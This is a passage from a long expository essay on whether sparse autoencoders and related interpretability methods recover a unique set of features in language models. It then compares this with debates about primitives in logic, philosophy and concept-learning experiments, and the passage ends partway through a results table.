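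In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They then matched the latents in the two dictionaries one-to-one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For a dictionary with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

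Even with nine seeds for the Pythia dictionary, about 35 per cent of an average run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Some of these latents had good labels. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, but its similarity to the latent it was matched with in another run was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss units that people would find meaningful.

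Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. They classed 52.2 per cent of latents as stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and 9.8 per cent as unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

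Leask and colleagues had reported much higher agreement for GPT-2 Small, so the results cover a wide range:

| Study | Model | Latents | Latents with a match in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | fewer than 32,768 | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

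All these studies used a threshold of 0.7. Pairing latents one-to-one instead of matching each to its nearest neighbour made almost no difference in comparisons by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, which may partly explain why their figures are lower. Training time cannot explain the gap, because both groups found that longer training increases agreement, and Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens while Gerasimov and colleagues normally used 1 billion.

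The autoencoder's design seems to matter more. The earlier GPT-2 dictionaries used ReLU with an L1 penalty. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried this design on their layer, with about as many active latents, 81.0 per cent were stable and 0.3 per cent unstable. But the reconstructions explained 83.3 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.2 per cent for TopK. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement also fell as they added latents or allowed more of them to be active at once.

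Even the ranking of designs changes between studies. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a consistency score of 0.88 for TopK and 0.75 for ReLU on a vision model, with roughly 30 active latents. Because each figure applies only to a particular combination of network, layer, design and size, no single percentage measures how far the activations determine a dictionary.

### Unstable latents in stable regions

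A latent that fails to reappear in a second run may have been an accident of the first, or both runs may have found the same region of activation space and divided it along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the second explanation was possible, using artificial data in 32 dimensions. They made 80 features with directions spread across the whole space and 20 more with directions in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly on every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was far more consistent across runs than the directions within it.

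The spark condition explains the difference. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so a sum of several of the 20 features has more than one sparse description. Different runs can produce different descriptions without losing accuracy.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents also occupied a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, and the regions they occupied in different runs closely matched. But the effective dimension of these regions was about 60 per cent that of the full space, compared with 80 per cent for the stable latents, so the match is much less specific than agreement on a plane would be. The researchers say their evidence does not prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

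The latents that change between runs also seem to matter less. Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for how rarely they fire. The labels for unstable latents also described fragments of words more often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of them, compared with 11.3 per cent of the labels for stable latents. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, so the stable latents in the ordinary model reflect something that the network acquired in training.

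### Agreement from a shared starting point

Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, seemed to solve the problem of unstable dictionaries. They require every direction to be a weighted average of a fixed set of reference points, usually the centres of clusters in the activations. Separate runs then produced very similar dictionaries.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this agreement to the starting point. The clustering always gives the same centres, and the decoder starts with these centres as its directions, so two runs have identical dictionaries before training begins. When Brzozowski and Chung started each run from random directions instead, the average distance between the dictionaries, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the nearest pairs, was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary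 TopK autoencoders. In this experiment, on Pythia 160M, the archetypal constraint made the runs converge more slowly.

They therefore distinguish stability (agreement at the end of training) from stabilisation (convergence from different starting points). Only stabilisation is evidence that the data favour a particular dictionary. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for all the Gemma Scope dictionaries, so similarities between latents in different layers of Gemma 2 may partly come from the shared seed.

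Cosine similarity can also exaggerate agreement. If all the activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, so do the cluster centres, and any two of them look similar. On Pythia 160M, Brzozowski and Chung found that subtracting the mean activation reduced the average similarity between different centres from 0.362 to 0.002.

### How well random directions do

If training finds real units, a trained dictionary should clearly outperform one with random directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested three kinds of restricted autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The first keeps the decoder directions fixed at random values while the encoder learns when each latent should fire. The second lets each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at or above 0.8. The third keeps the encoder's directions random and trains the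 decoder.

The automated interpretability score was 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, but not every kind of random dictionary did so well. With the BatchTopK design, which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens, the autoencoder with restricted movement scored 0.88. But when the encoder was random, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent restricted to a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction has practically no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature, but it can still point partly towards one. Let r be the starting direction and f the direction of a feature perpendicular to r, both of length 1. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the restriction and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. The fully fixed directions are therefore the cleaner test.

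For BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents and starting directions drawn evenly from the whole space, the other scores were:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Classification with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
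| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In the classification test, a single latent has to identify something about a text, such as its language or a person's profession. The editing test transfers latent values from one word to another. A successful edit might change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leave the language spoken there as French.

Fully trained dictionaries did best on reconstruction, with a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons, which covered different models, layers and designs. Their advantage was significant in 21 comparisons on classification and 20 on editing. Training therefore improves on random directions, but a high classification score, like a good label, is weak evidence about any particular direction, because with more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a given topic by chance.

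Random directions are less likely to pass a test of agreement between runs. Two separate sets of fixed random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma 2 2B would have almost no pairs with a similarity above 0.7, however good their labels were. Stable latents are therefore unlikely to result from chance and generous labelling.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

When two runs return different dictionaries of similar quality, the activations and the training objective do not determine which is correct. There may still be a correct answer, because these provide only one kind of evidence. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, the 20 features in the plane were definite because the researchers had chosen them, even though the autoencoders did not recover them consistently. A further analysis partly recovered the original directions by grouping examples where only one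 unstable latent was active.

A real network may have no correct dictionary to recover. Suppose a network represents a position on a map as a point in a plane, and its later layers respond only to the position. North and east would describe the plane as well as north-east and north-west, and nothing in the network would make either pair the correct one. This would be indeterminacy, and different training runs could disagree much as they do in the artificial case. Indeterminacy would defeat Fodor's 1981 argument, but underdetermination need not, because the argument does not depend on anyone being able to discover which concepts are primitive.

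Even if every run produced the same dictionary, that dictionary might not be correct. All runs share a training objective, so they can all learn the same distortion if the objective rewards it, such as a latent for words starting with "S" that never fires on "short". The autoencoder also receives no information about what happens after the layer it is trained on. If two networks were identical through the sixth layer and different afterwards, autoencoders trained on the sixth layer would find the same latents in both, even if only one network used them. To tell the networks apart, researchers would have to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

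## Would a better method settle the vocabulary?

The activations and the usual training objective do not determine a single dictionary, so researchers have proposed further rules for choosing the units. Some rules penalize larger dictionaries, some protect general latents from absorption, and some apply to the network's weights instead of its activations. Several greatly reduce absorption, but each depends on a setting or an assumption that partly determines how narrow the units are. Other research suggests that networks represent some things along curves, in which case there may be no correct list of directions.

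### Choosing the shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits which latents are active and their values, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation. The rule is to fix a tolerated reconstruction error and then choose the dictionary whose messages need the fewest bits. If L0 latents out of D are active and each value takes B bits, a message needs at most about

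L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits, because it takes log₂ D bits to specify one latent. A larger dictionary usually lowers L0 but raises log₂ D, so this rule charges for dictionary size, which a sparsity penalty ignores.

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 active latents per token and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would take about 2,006 bits, not the 13,993 given in the paper, which seems to come from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The 25,000-latent dictionary still uses the fewest bits, though by a smaller margin than the paper reports, and it explains only 93 per cent of the variance, while the other two methods lose nothing.

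The rule also says when splitting is worthwhile. Suppose a network represents two properties, A and B, each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each, and both fire when both properties are present. Another has three latents that never fire together, for A without B, B without A, and A AND B. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the dictionary with three latents always has the lower L0. But its messages are not always shorter. If a latent is active with probability p, it takes on average

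H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits to send whether it is active. If A and B each occur on 10 per cent of tokens, the costs are:

| Tokens with both A and B | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The rule rejects the latent for A AND B when the two properties are independent, and accepts it once they occur together on about 2.5 per cent of tokens, a correlation of about 0.16. In the earlier example, it would use separate latents for colours and shapes if they were independent and there were enough colours and shapes. But if the training text mentioned blue squares more often, the rule could add a latent for them even though the network had not changed.

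The result also depends on sending each latent separately. A code that sent the whole pattern of active latents at once would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries, because both carry the same information. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out such codes because people must be able to interpret each latent on its own. This is a reasonable requirement for an explanation, but it comes from the reader's needs rather than from the network.

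For nested properties, the rule can favour the general latent that a sparsity penalty would remove. Suppose 20 per cent of tokens concern animals and half of these concern birds. Encoding separate latents for birds and for other animals takes 0.938 bits per token. Encoding one latent for animals and another for birds takes 0.922 bits if the sender reports whether the bird latent is active only when the animal latent is, although L0 rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The saving is only possible if the code has this hierarchy built in.

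The researchers tested their rule on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained autoencoders of different widths to the same reconstruction error and compared the description lengths. The dictionary with the shortest description had latents resembling strokes that several digits share. Wider, sparser dictionaries had latents resembling whole digits, and narrower ones had small fragments. Strokes are sensible parts of digits, but these autoencoders described the images rather than a network's activations, so the test does not show that the rule finds the units a network uses. Researchers must also choose how much error to tolerate, and a stricter limit can favour a different dictionary.

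### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, protect general latents by training several dictionaries at once, each containing the one before it, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can without the others. So do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. Apart from a term that revives inactive latents, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

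L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose again that a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the smallest dictionary has a latent only for the parent. When both features are present, this dictionary misses the child and has a squared error of 1. If the parent's latent stayed off because a later latent had absorbed the parent feature, the error would be 2. The full dictionary would still reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the smallest one does not include the later latent.

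At 40 active latents per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first-letter features, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. The nested dictionary needed one latent per letter on average, and the ordinary one needed three. But the nested dictionary explained 70 per cent of the variance, compared with 72 per cent for the ordinary one, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, this latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested dictionary of 25,000 had both a latent for "Lily" and a general one that still fired on the name.

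First letters are a good test because the experiment with "short" showed that Gemma 2 2B uses them. The results therefore support Bussmann and colleagues' view that the training objective causes much of the damage and that researchers can repair it. This conclusion is harder to apply to base64, because nobody knows whether the network has a general base64 feature to protect.

The researcher must also choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues tried drawing the sizes at random during training, but fixed sizes scored slightly better. The early latents are general in the sense that they reduce the error on many tokens. This favours common features over rare ones, whether or not they are primitive. The early latents may also hedge, because the smallest dictionary lacks latents for many child features.

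### Discouraging similar latents

Jin and colleagues add a penalty computed over many tokens at once. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on 100 tokens. One latent can represent it on all of them, or two latents can each represent it on 50. The ordinary L1 penalty is 100 either way. The new penalty takes the square root of each latent's summed squared values, which gives √100 = 10 for the single latent and √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1 for the pair. It applies to each latent and its most similar neighbour, in proportion to the square of their cosine similarity, so it is zero for perpendicular latents.

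They compared the designs on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token, and five training runs each:

| Design | Absorption rate | Average similarity to nearest latent | Preservation of the model's output (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
| BatchTopK with the new penalty | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

The nested design is best at preventing absorption, while the new penalty does better on the other two measures. The researchers also prove that, for a pair of latents, the penalty discourages absorption if the strengths of the two features meet a certain condition. That condition held for 88.1 per cent of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they checked.

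How far the penalty merges latents depends on its weight. In a separate series of tests, the absorption rate fell from 0.193 at a weight of 0.1 to 0.135 at 1, 0.059 at 5 and 0.043 at 10. Jin and colleagues chose 5 because reconstruction got worse at 10. That is a sensible practical limit, but it doesn't show that a weight of 5 separates the network's own features correctly. The method also assumes that latents with similar directions are duplicates, and the researchers acknowledge that it may suppress distinct features with similar directions.

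### Building in a tree

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each latent below the top level has a parent and can fire only if the parent does. As in the nested design, each level has to reconstruct the activation together with the levels above it. During training, an algorithm reassigns inactive latents to parents that still have a large total error.

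Earlier researchers had looked for hierarchies by checking whether one latent fires almost every time another does. Cao and colleagues show that this test can fail badly. One latent responded mainly to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but it also fired weakly on words like "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political words counted as its child. Another latent, which had no clear meaning, fired on about 20 per cent of tokens and therefore counted as a parent of many unrelated latents. Cao and colleagues add the condition that the parent's direction must help to reconstruct the child's concept. They find that concept's direction by training a probe to detect when the child latent fires. The condition removes many false pairs, but since the child latent defines the concept, meeting the condition does not show that the network uses the concept.

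In GPT-2 Small, the tree design found many more parent–child pairs by this measure than the alternatives did, and it roughly matched the nested design on absorption. But it also had more inactive latents than other designs, and some of its pairs still failed the new condition. The researchers fixed the number of levels and the size of each in advance. One version had two levels, with 6,144 latents in the upper and 18,432 in the lower, and another spread the same total over four levels.

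The gate prevents a child feature from firing without its parent, and would do so even if the autoencoder were trained on activations with no hierarchy. The built-in tree is therefore not evidence that the network organizes its own features that way.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found that such a structure can fail to produce a meaningful hierarchy of concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, they tested six designs on image encoders, networks that turn pictures into vectors. One design (not the one by Cao and colleagues) had a fixed hierarchy of 361 general latents, each with 16 supposedly narrower latents under it. The lower latents fired along with their parents, as the design required, but many had no clear meaning or were more abstract than their parents.

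For the other designs, the researchers built the hierarchies afterwards by linking latents that usually fired together on 500,000 images, and evaluated them on another 500,000. Even an ordinary TopK dictionary grouped related latents sensibly, but the parents and children seldom fired consistently. The nested designs reduced complete absorption but still showed what the paper calls soft absorption, where both latents fire but the parent's value tends to fall as the child's rises. Checking only whether each latent is active would miss this.

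Most of the hierarchies had two levels. The exception was a relative of the Matryoshka design that varies the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size. It placed several kinds of bird under a general latent for birds, along with angels, presumably because of their wings. It also grouped swimming pools with billiard tables. The encoder was trained on captioned pictures, and captions for both can include the word "pool", so this odd grouping probably reflects something in the network. The main patterns were similar across three encoders, which suggests that the training methods cause most of the difficulties. These results are for images, however, and the problems may differ in language models.

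### Splitting the weights

A different approach begins with the weights, the numbers that a network learns in training and then applies to every input. Shi and colleagues describe parameter decomposition as splitting the trained weights themselves into components. In a simple case, a layer's weights form a matrix W that turns an incoming vector x into Wx, and the aim is to find simpler matrices that add up to W:

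W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

If only a few components of a layer's weight matrix matter for a given input, they explain what the layer does to that input. Decomposing the weights uses information that a sparse autoencoder lacks, because the weights of later layers determine what happens to an activation next. The components must also add up to the original matrix, so researchers cannot add one and leave the others unchanged, as they could with a dictionary.

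But the sum does not determine the components. Suppose W doubles every vector in a plane. It could consist of one component that doubles the part along (1, 0) and another that doubles the part along (0, 1). Components for (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) add up to the same matrix. If every input lies along (1, 0) or (0, 1), each input needs only one component from the first pair but both from the second, so the data may favour the first pair. Inputs along (0.6, 0.8) or (0.8, −0.6) could favour the second pair, even though the weights are the same.

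Parameter decomposition also requires choosing how finely to divide the network. The whole matrix W counts as a single component that is exact for every input, so a rule that only minimized the number of components in use would never split it. To get smaller components, the method must also penalize each component's complexity, for instance by the number of independent directions it acts on. A larger penalty favours many simple components over a few complicated ones. The weights do not determine how large the penalty should be.

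### Units that are not single directions

All the dictionary methods assume that the network's units are directions, but days of the week may be an exception. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days and the months in circles, so that Sunday is next to Monday and December next to January. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025), Gurnee and colleagues found that a model performing a counting task represents the count along a curve.

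Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for more such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as day, age, temperature or colour, and plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. Similar values lay close together on smooth curves or surfaces. Colours, for example, formed a bowl-shaped surface on which position depended on hue and lightness. When Bhalla, Fel and colleagues gradually moved an activation from the average position for "Wednesday" to that for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually.

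An autoencoder can represent a circle in two very different ways. A circle lies in a plane, so four latents pointing north, south, east and west can reconstruct every point on it, with at most two active at a time. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, because one small group of latents covers the whole shape. Alternatively, each latent can cover a short arc, which they call tiling. If the circle has radius 1, the latents are evenly spaced and only the nearest one is active, the average squared error is:

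| Latents around the circle | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.065 |
| 14 | 0.017 |
| 28 | 0.004 |

Each doubling removes about three quarters of the remaining error, but no finite number of latents removes all of it. A researcher comparing these dictionaries would see broad latents give way to narrower ones at each step, just as in feature splitting, although the network represented the same circle throughout. In such cases, splitting is the result of imposing a discrete list on a continuous quantity, and it has no natural place to stop. (The days themselves are a poor example of this, since there are only seven of them, but temperatures and colours have no such limit.)

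The position of the tiles is also arbitrary. If the activations are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all seven latents by the same angle leaves the average error unchanged. Two training runs could therefore find different but equally good latents, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the disagreement between runs. Neighbouring tiles can point in similar directions, so Jin and colleagues' penalty could treat them as duplicates.

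In practice, the researchers found a mixture of capture and tiling, with many redundant latents firing for the same point. They tested the causes with 512 latents on artificial data made from known shapes in 128 dimensions. Capture worked best with about four active latents. With fewer, latents from unrelated groups represented pieces of the same shape, and with more, individual latents became less specific. Even then, they could recover the shapes by finding groups of latents that fired together, or avoided firing together, more than chance would predict. This suggests the dictionary still contained the information, but reading its latents one at a time was the wrong way to find it.

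Bhalla and colleagues propose treating whole shapes as the basic units. This would avoid counting tiles, but someone would still have to decide which shapes are units. For example, the surface for colours could be one two-dimensional unit, or a combination of two units, one for hue and one for lightness. The researchers assume that real networks are sums of separate shapes as a working assumption, without claiming that this is true. They describe their use of the word "manifold" for the shapes as "partly hope".

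Prieto and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation, in which correlated one-dimensional features produce the circles. Suppose each day of the week has its own direction, and the directions of neighbouring days overlap more than those of distant days. If the overlap depends only on the distance between the days, a plot of the seven directions along their two main axes of variation can show an evenly spaced ring. The network would then have seven separate features, and a dictionary with one latent for each day would be correct. If the circle is the unit, the same dictionary is only one of many ways to divide it.

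The gradual change from Wednesday to Thursday fits both explanations, because a point halfway between the two days could be a position on a circle or a mixture of two features that makes both answers fairly likely. Knowing what later layers do with the angle would be more informative. Engels and colleagues reported that models use the circles to calculate with days and months, for instance to find the day two days after Monday, which gives the circular explanation some support. But this result concerns a few cyclical concepts and does not show how much of a network's other activity has the same form.

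Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of the early research on sparse autoencoders, no longer treats a complete account of a network as its main goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the earlier aim as fully understanding a network's mechanisms by decomposing it into interpretable components and explaining how they interact. This has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on research that could help AI safety within about 18 months, and it also studies models at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons for the change are largely practical, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour and to monitor reasoning that models do not put into words, so the decision is only weak evidence about whether a complete list of components exists.

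## Is there one right set of primitives in logic or in human thought?

Researchers may be unable to tell which dictionary is correct because they lack evidence about the network, but a choice of primitives can stay open even when no evidence is missing. The simplest case is propositional logic, which studies how the truth of compound statements depends on the truth of their parts. Logicians know all its rules and can check any of its statements mechanically, yet they can choose between several sets of primitives.

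### One logic, several starting points

Suppose a logician takes NOT and AND as primitives. NOT p is true if p is false, and p AND q is true if both p and q are true. She can then define the other connectives. For example, p OR q is true unless both p and q are false, so she can define it as NOT (NOT p AND NOT q). Similarly, p NAND q (short for "not and") is true unless both p and q are true, so in her system it is an abbreviation for NOT (p AND q).

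A second logician might start with NAND as the only primitive. (Older textbooks often call it "alternate denial", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sheffer Stroke*.) He can define the first logician's primitives as follows:

NOT p = p NAND p

p AND q = (p NAND q) NAND (p NAND q)

p NAND p is false when p is true and true when p is false, so it is equivalent to NOT p. The definition of AND negates p NAND q in the same way, which gives p AND q. Every statement in one system therefore has an equivalent in the other. Both systems can express all sixteen ways of assigning true or false to the four combinations of p and q, just as the learner with GREEN and TRIANGULAR could express sixteen concepts.

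The systems differ in which statements are short. The shortest formulas need this many connectives:

| Statement | NOT and AND as primitives | NAND as primitive |
|---|---|---|
| NOT p | 1 | 1 |
| p AND q | 1 | 3 |
| p OR q | 4 | 3 |
| p NAND q | 2 | 1 |
| Exactly one of p and q | 7 | 5 |

AND is primitive in one system and defined in the other, even though the logicians can agree on every entry in this table. No further discovery about propositional logic would show that AND is really primitive. A preference for fewer primitives would favour NAND over the pair, but not over NOR ("neither p nor q"), which is also sufficient on its own.

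### Goodman and Quine

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought the same freedom exists in much larger systems. His book *The Structure of Appearance* (1951) shows how to define many terms from a few. In *Extralogical Bases*, a chapter of a later edition, Goodman (1977) uses "extralogical basis" to mean all of a system's primitives except those on his list of basic logical terms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) compares Goodman's system with an earlier one by Rudolf Carnap. Carnap started from momentary experiences, each comprising everything a person experiences at one time, and constructed colours and other qualities as groups of similar experiences. Goodman started from the qualities and constructed experiences by combining, for instance, a colour with a place and a time. Red is therefore constructed in Carnap's system but primitive in Goodman's.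 Goodman wrote that Carnap's elements "simply constitute one possible starting point", and that it did not matter to the system whether they came first in anyone's knowledge. *Construction and Cognition* (Elgin, 2009) discusses how Goodman built everyday objects out of sensory qualities, and considered the system viable, without believing that objects are nothing more than such qualities. His view of starting points helps explain this position.

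Goodman judged a definition by whether it preserves the relations among the things it defines. We can define a point in space as a certain class of straight lines or as a certain set of ever smaller spheres with the same centre. These are different objects, but both stand in the relations that geometry requires of points. In his theory of parts and wholes, Goodman used "overlaps" (shares a part with) as the primitive in one version and "is discrete from" (shares no part with) in another, and he could define "part" from either.

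Not every starting point is adequate, though. Carnap's method starts only from which pairs of experiences are alike in some respect. It treats a group of mutually similar experiences as a quality if no other experience can be added to the group. If green never occurs without black, but black sometimes occurs without green, the green experiences are always part of the larger group of black ones, so the method finds black but misses green. Labradors and dogs, which caused trouble for sparse autoencoders, are nested in the same way. Goodman allows a choice only among systems that preserve the relevant relations, and Carnap's method doesn't preserve them here.

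W. V. Quine, who wrote with Goodman in the 1940s, reached a more radical conclusion about meaning. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is present whenever the other is. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the answer could fit either meaning, depending on how she translates "same". Quine held that conflicting translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

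Quine's argument depends on his view that meaning is determined only by how people are disposed to respond to what others can observe. Fodor would not accept this, because two people could give the same answers while using different mental symbols. The argument is also about what words mean, while the question about primitives is which representations have others as parts. It supports indeterminacy about primitives only if we assume that nothing inside the speaker's head is relevant.

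### Sider on the structure of reality

The metaphysician Theodore Sider thinks that some sets of basic terms are objectively better than others. In *Writing the Book of the World*, Sider (2011) imagines a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a flat boundary and blue on the other. Its observers ignore the boundary and divide the universe along a diagonal, calling one side "bred" and the other "rue". Everything they say is true, and they never mention red or blue. Sider nevertheless thinks they have the wrong concepts, because their dividing line does not follow the world's structure. He opens a later summary of the book, in *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World* (2013), with the view he opposes, Goodman's claim that there is no "ready-made world".

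Sider argues that we cannot define the world's structure by looking for simple words, because different languages can have simple words for different concepts. ELECTRON OR COW looks artificial because it contains OR, but another language could have a single word, "blurg", for electrons and cows, and its speakers might need OR to say what we mean by "cow". Similarly, a change of primitives made TRIANGULAR complex in the case of GREEN and MATCHING. For Sider, a choice of primitives is a claim about reality, and we should judge it by how much it helps to explain, as we would judge the claim that electrons exist.

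Sider extends this to logical words. He is reluctant, for instance, to add second-order quantifiers (roughly, words that generalise over properties as well as objects) to a fundamental theory, because they would make it much more complicated. But neither NAND nor NOR is simpler than the other, because exchanging true and false throughout turns each into the other. Someone who believes in a privileged set of logical primitives would have to say that one of the two is fundamental although nobody could find out which, that the set contains redundant terms, or that neither belongs in it. This is a problem for the idea that logic has one minimal list of primitives, but not for Sider's example of red and blue.

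Even if one set of terms fits reality best, we could not infer from this which concepts are primitive in human thought. Sider himself separates how our brains represent a sentence like "There are tables" from what makes it true. A person's concept could have no other concepts as parts even if it matched no basic division in the world.

### Same function, different mechanism

One can believe that minds have definite primitives without claiming that logic or reality favours one set. Two machines can compute the same function using different basic operations. Suppose one calculator has a built-in multiplication circuit and another can only add. To find 7 × 80, the second adds 7 eighty times. Both calculators show 560, but multiplication is a basic operation in the first and a series of additions in the second. A mathematician can define multiplication as repeated addition without changing how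 the first calculator works.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also follow the same steps, using the same basic operations. He thought a theory of the mind should aim for strong equivalence, and that the time people take on different problems can be evidence about it. For example, a calculator that multiplies by repeated addition takes about ten times as long for 7 × 800 as for 7 × 80, while one that uses a different method need not.

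The system based on NAND and the system based on NOT and AND are weakly equivalent, so we can rewrite any formula of one in the other. It does not follow that a mind has no definite logical primitives, just as this would not follow for a processor with a particular set of built-in instructions. Two people might agree on every argument in propositional logic even if AND were a single step for one and three steps for the other. This shows only that minds could have definite primitives. Whether they do depends on whether they have basic operations in anything like the way a processor does.

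A sealed computer chip illustrates three situations that are easy to confuse. If we can observe only the chip's outputs, we cannot tell whether it computes AND with a single circuit or with several NAND circuits. This is underdetermination, and opening the chip would settle the question. If we open it and find NAND circuits, each made of several transistors, then a NAND circuit is basic in a diagram of the chip's logic and complex in a diagram of its transistors. Both descriptions are correct, because "basic" is relative to a level of description. Indeterminacy would arise only if two conflicting descriptions remained at the same level and no fact made either one correct.

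Fodor's 1981 argument for innate concepts can hold even if what counts as primitive depends on the level of description. Neurons and molecules make up every concept, but the argument requires only that, at the level of concepts, there is a definite answer about which ones are primitive. It would fail if there were no level of concepts.

### Comparing logical primitives by learning curves

Psychologists can study mental primitives indirectly, by measuring which concepts people find hard to learn. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) used this method to compare possible sets of logical primitives. (The third author is Noah Goodman, not the philosopher.) Earlier research had found that people prefer rules that are short in their own mental vocabulary. With AND, OR and NOT, "red or square" takes one connective, and "red or square but not both" takes at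 least four. If people also had a primitive for "exactly one of", both concepts would take one connective. So if people find the second concept harder, that suggests they lack this primitive.

The researchers taught 1,596 people 108 concepts online, though most people learned only a few. Each participant had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. They saw a set of one to five shapes that varied in colour, form and size, judged which were wudsy, and then saw the correct answers, which stayed on the screen. After 25 sets, they had made about 75 judgements. They were right 78 per cent of the time, while guessing would have been right 56 per cent of the time.

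For each set of primitives, the researchers built a statistical model of a learner. The model assigns every rule an initial probability, generally higher for shorter rules, and revises it after each set of examples. It also allows for random errors and fading memory. There were two sequences of examples for each concept, so the researchers could fit the models to the responses to one sequence and test them on the other. The score is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the new responses. For concepts that need only connectives like AND and OR, some of the results were:

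| Primitives | Points behind the best score | Variance in responses explained |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT, IMPLIES, IF AND ONLY IF | 0 | 88% |
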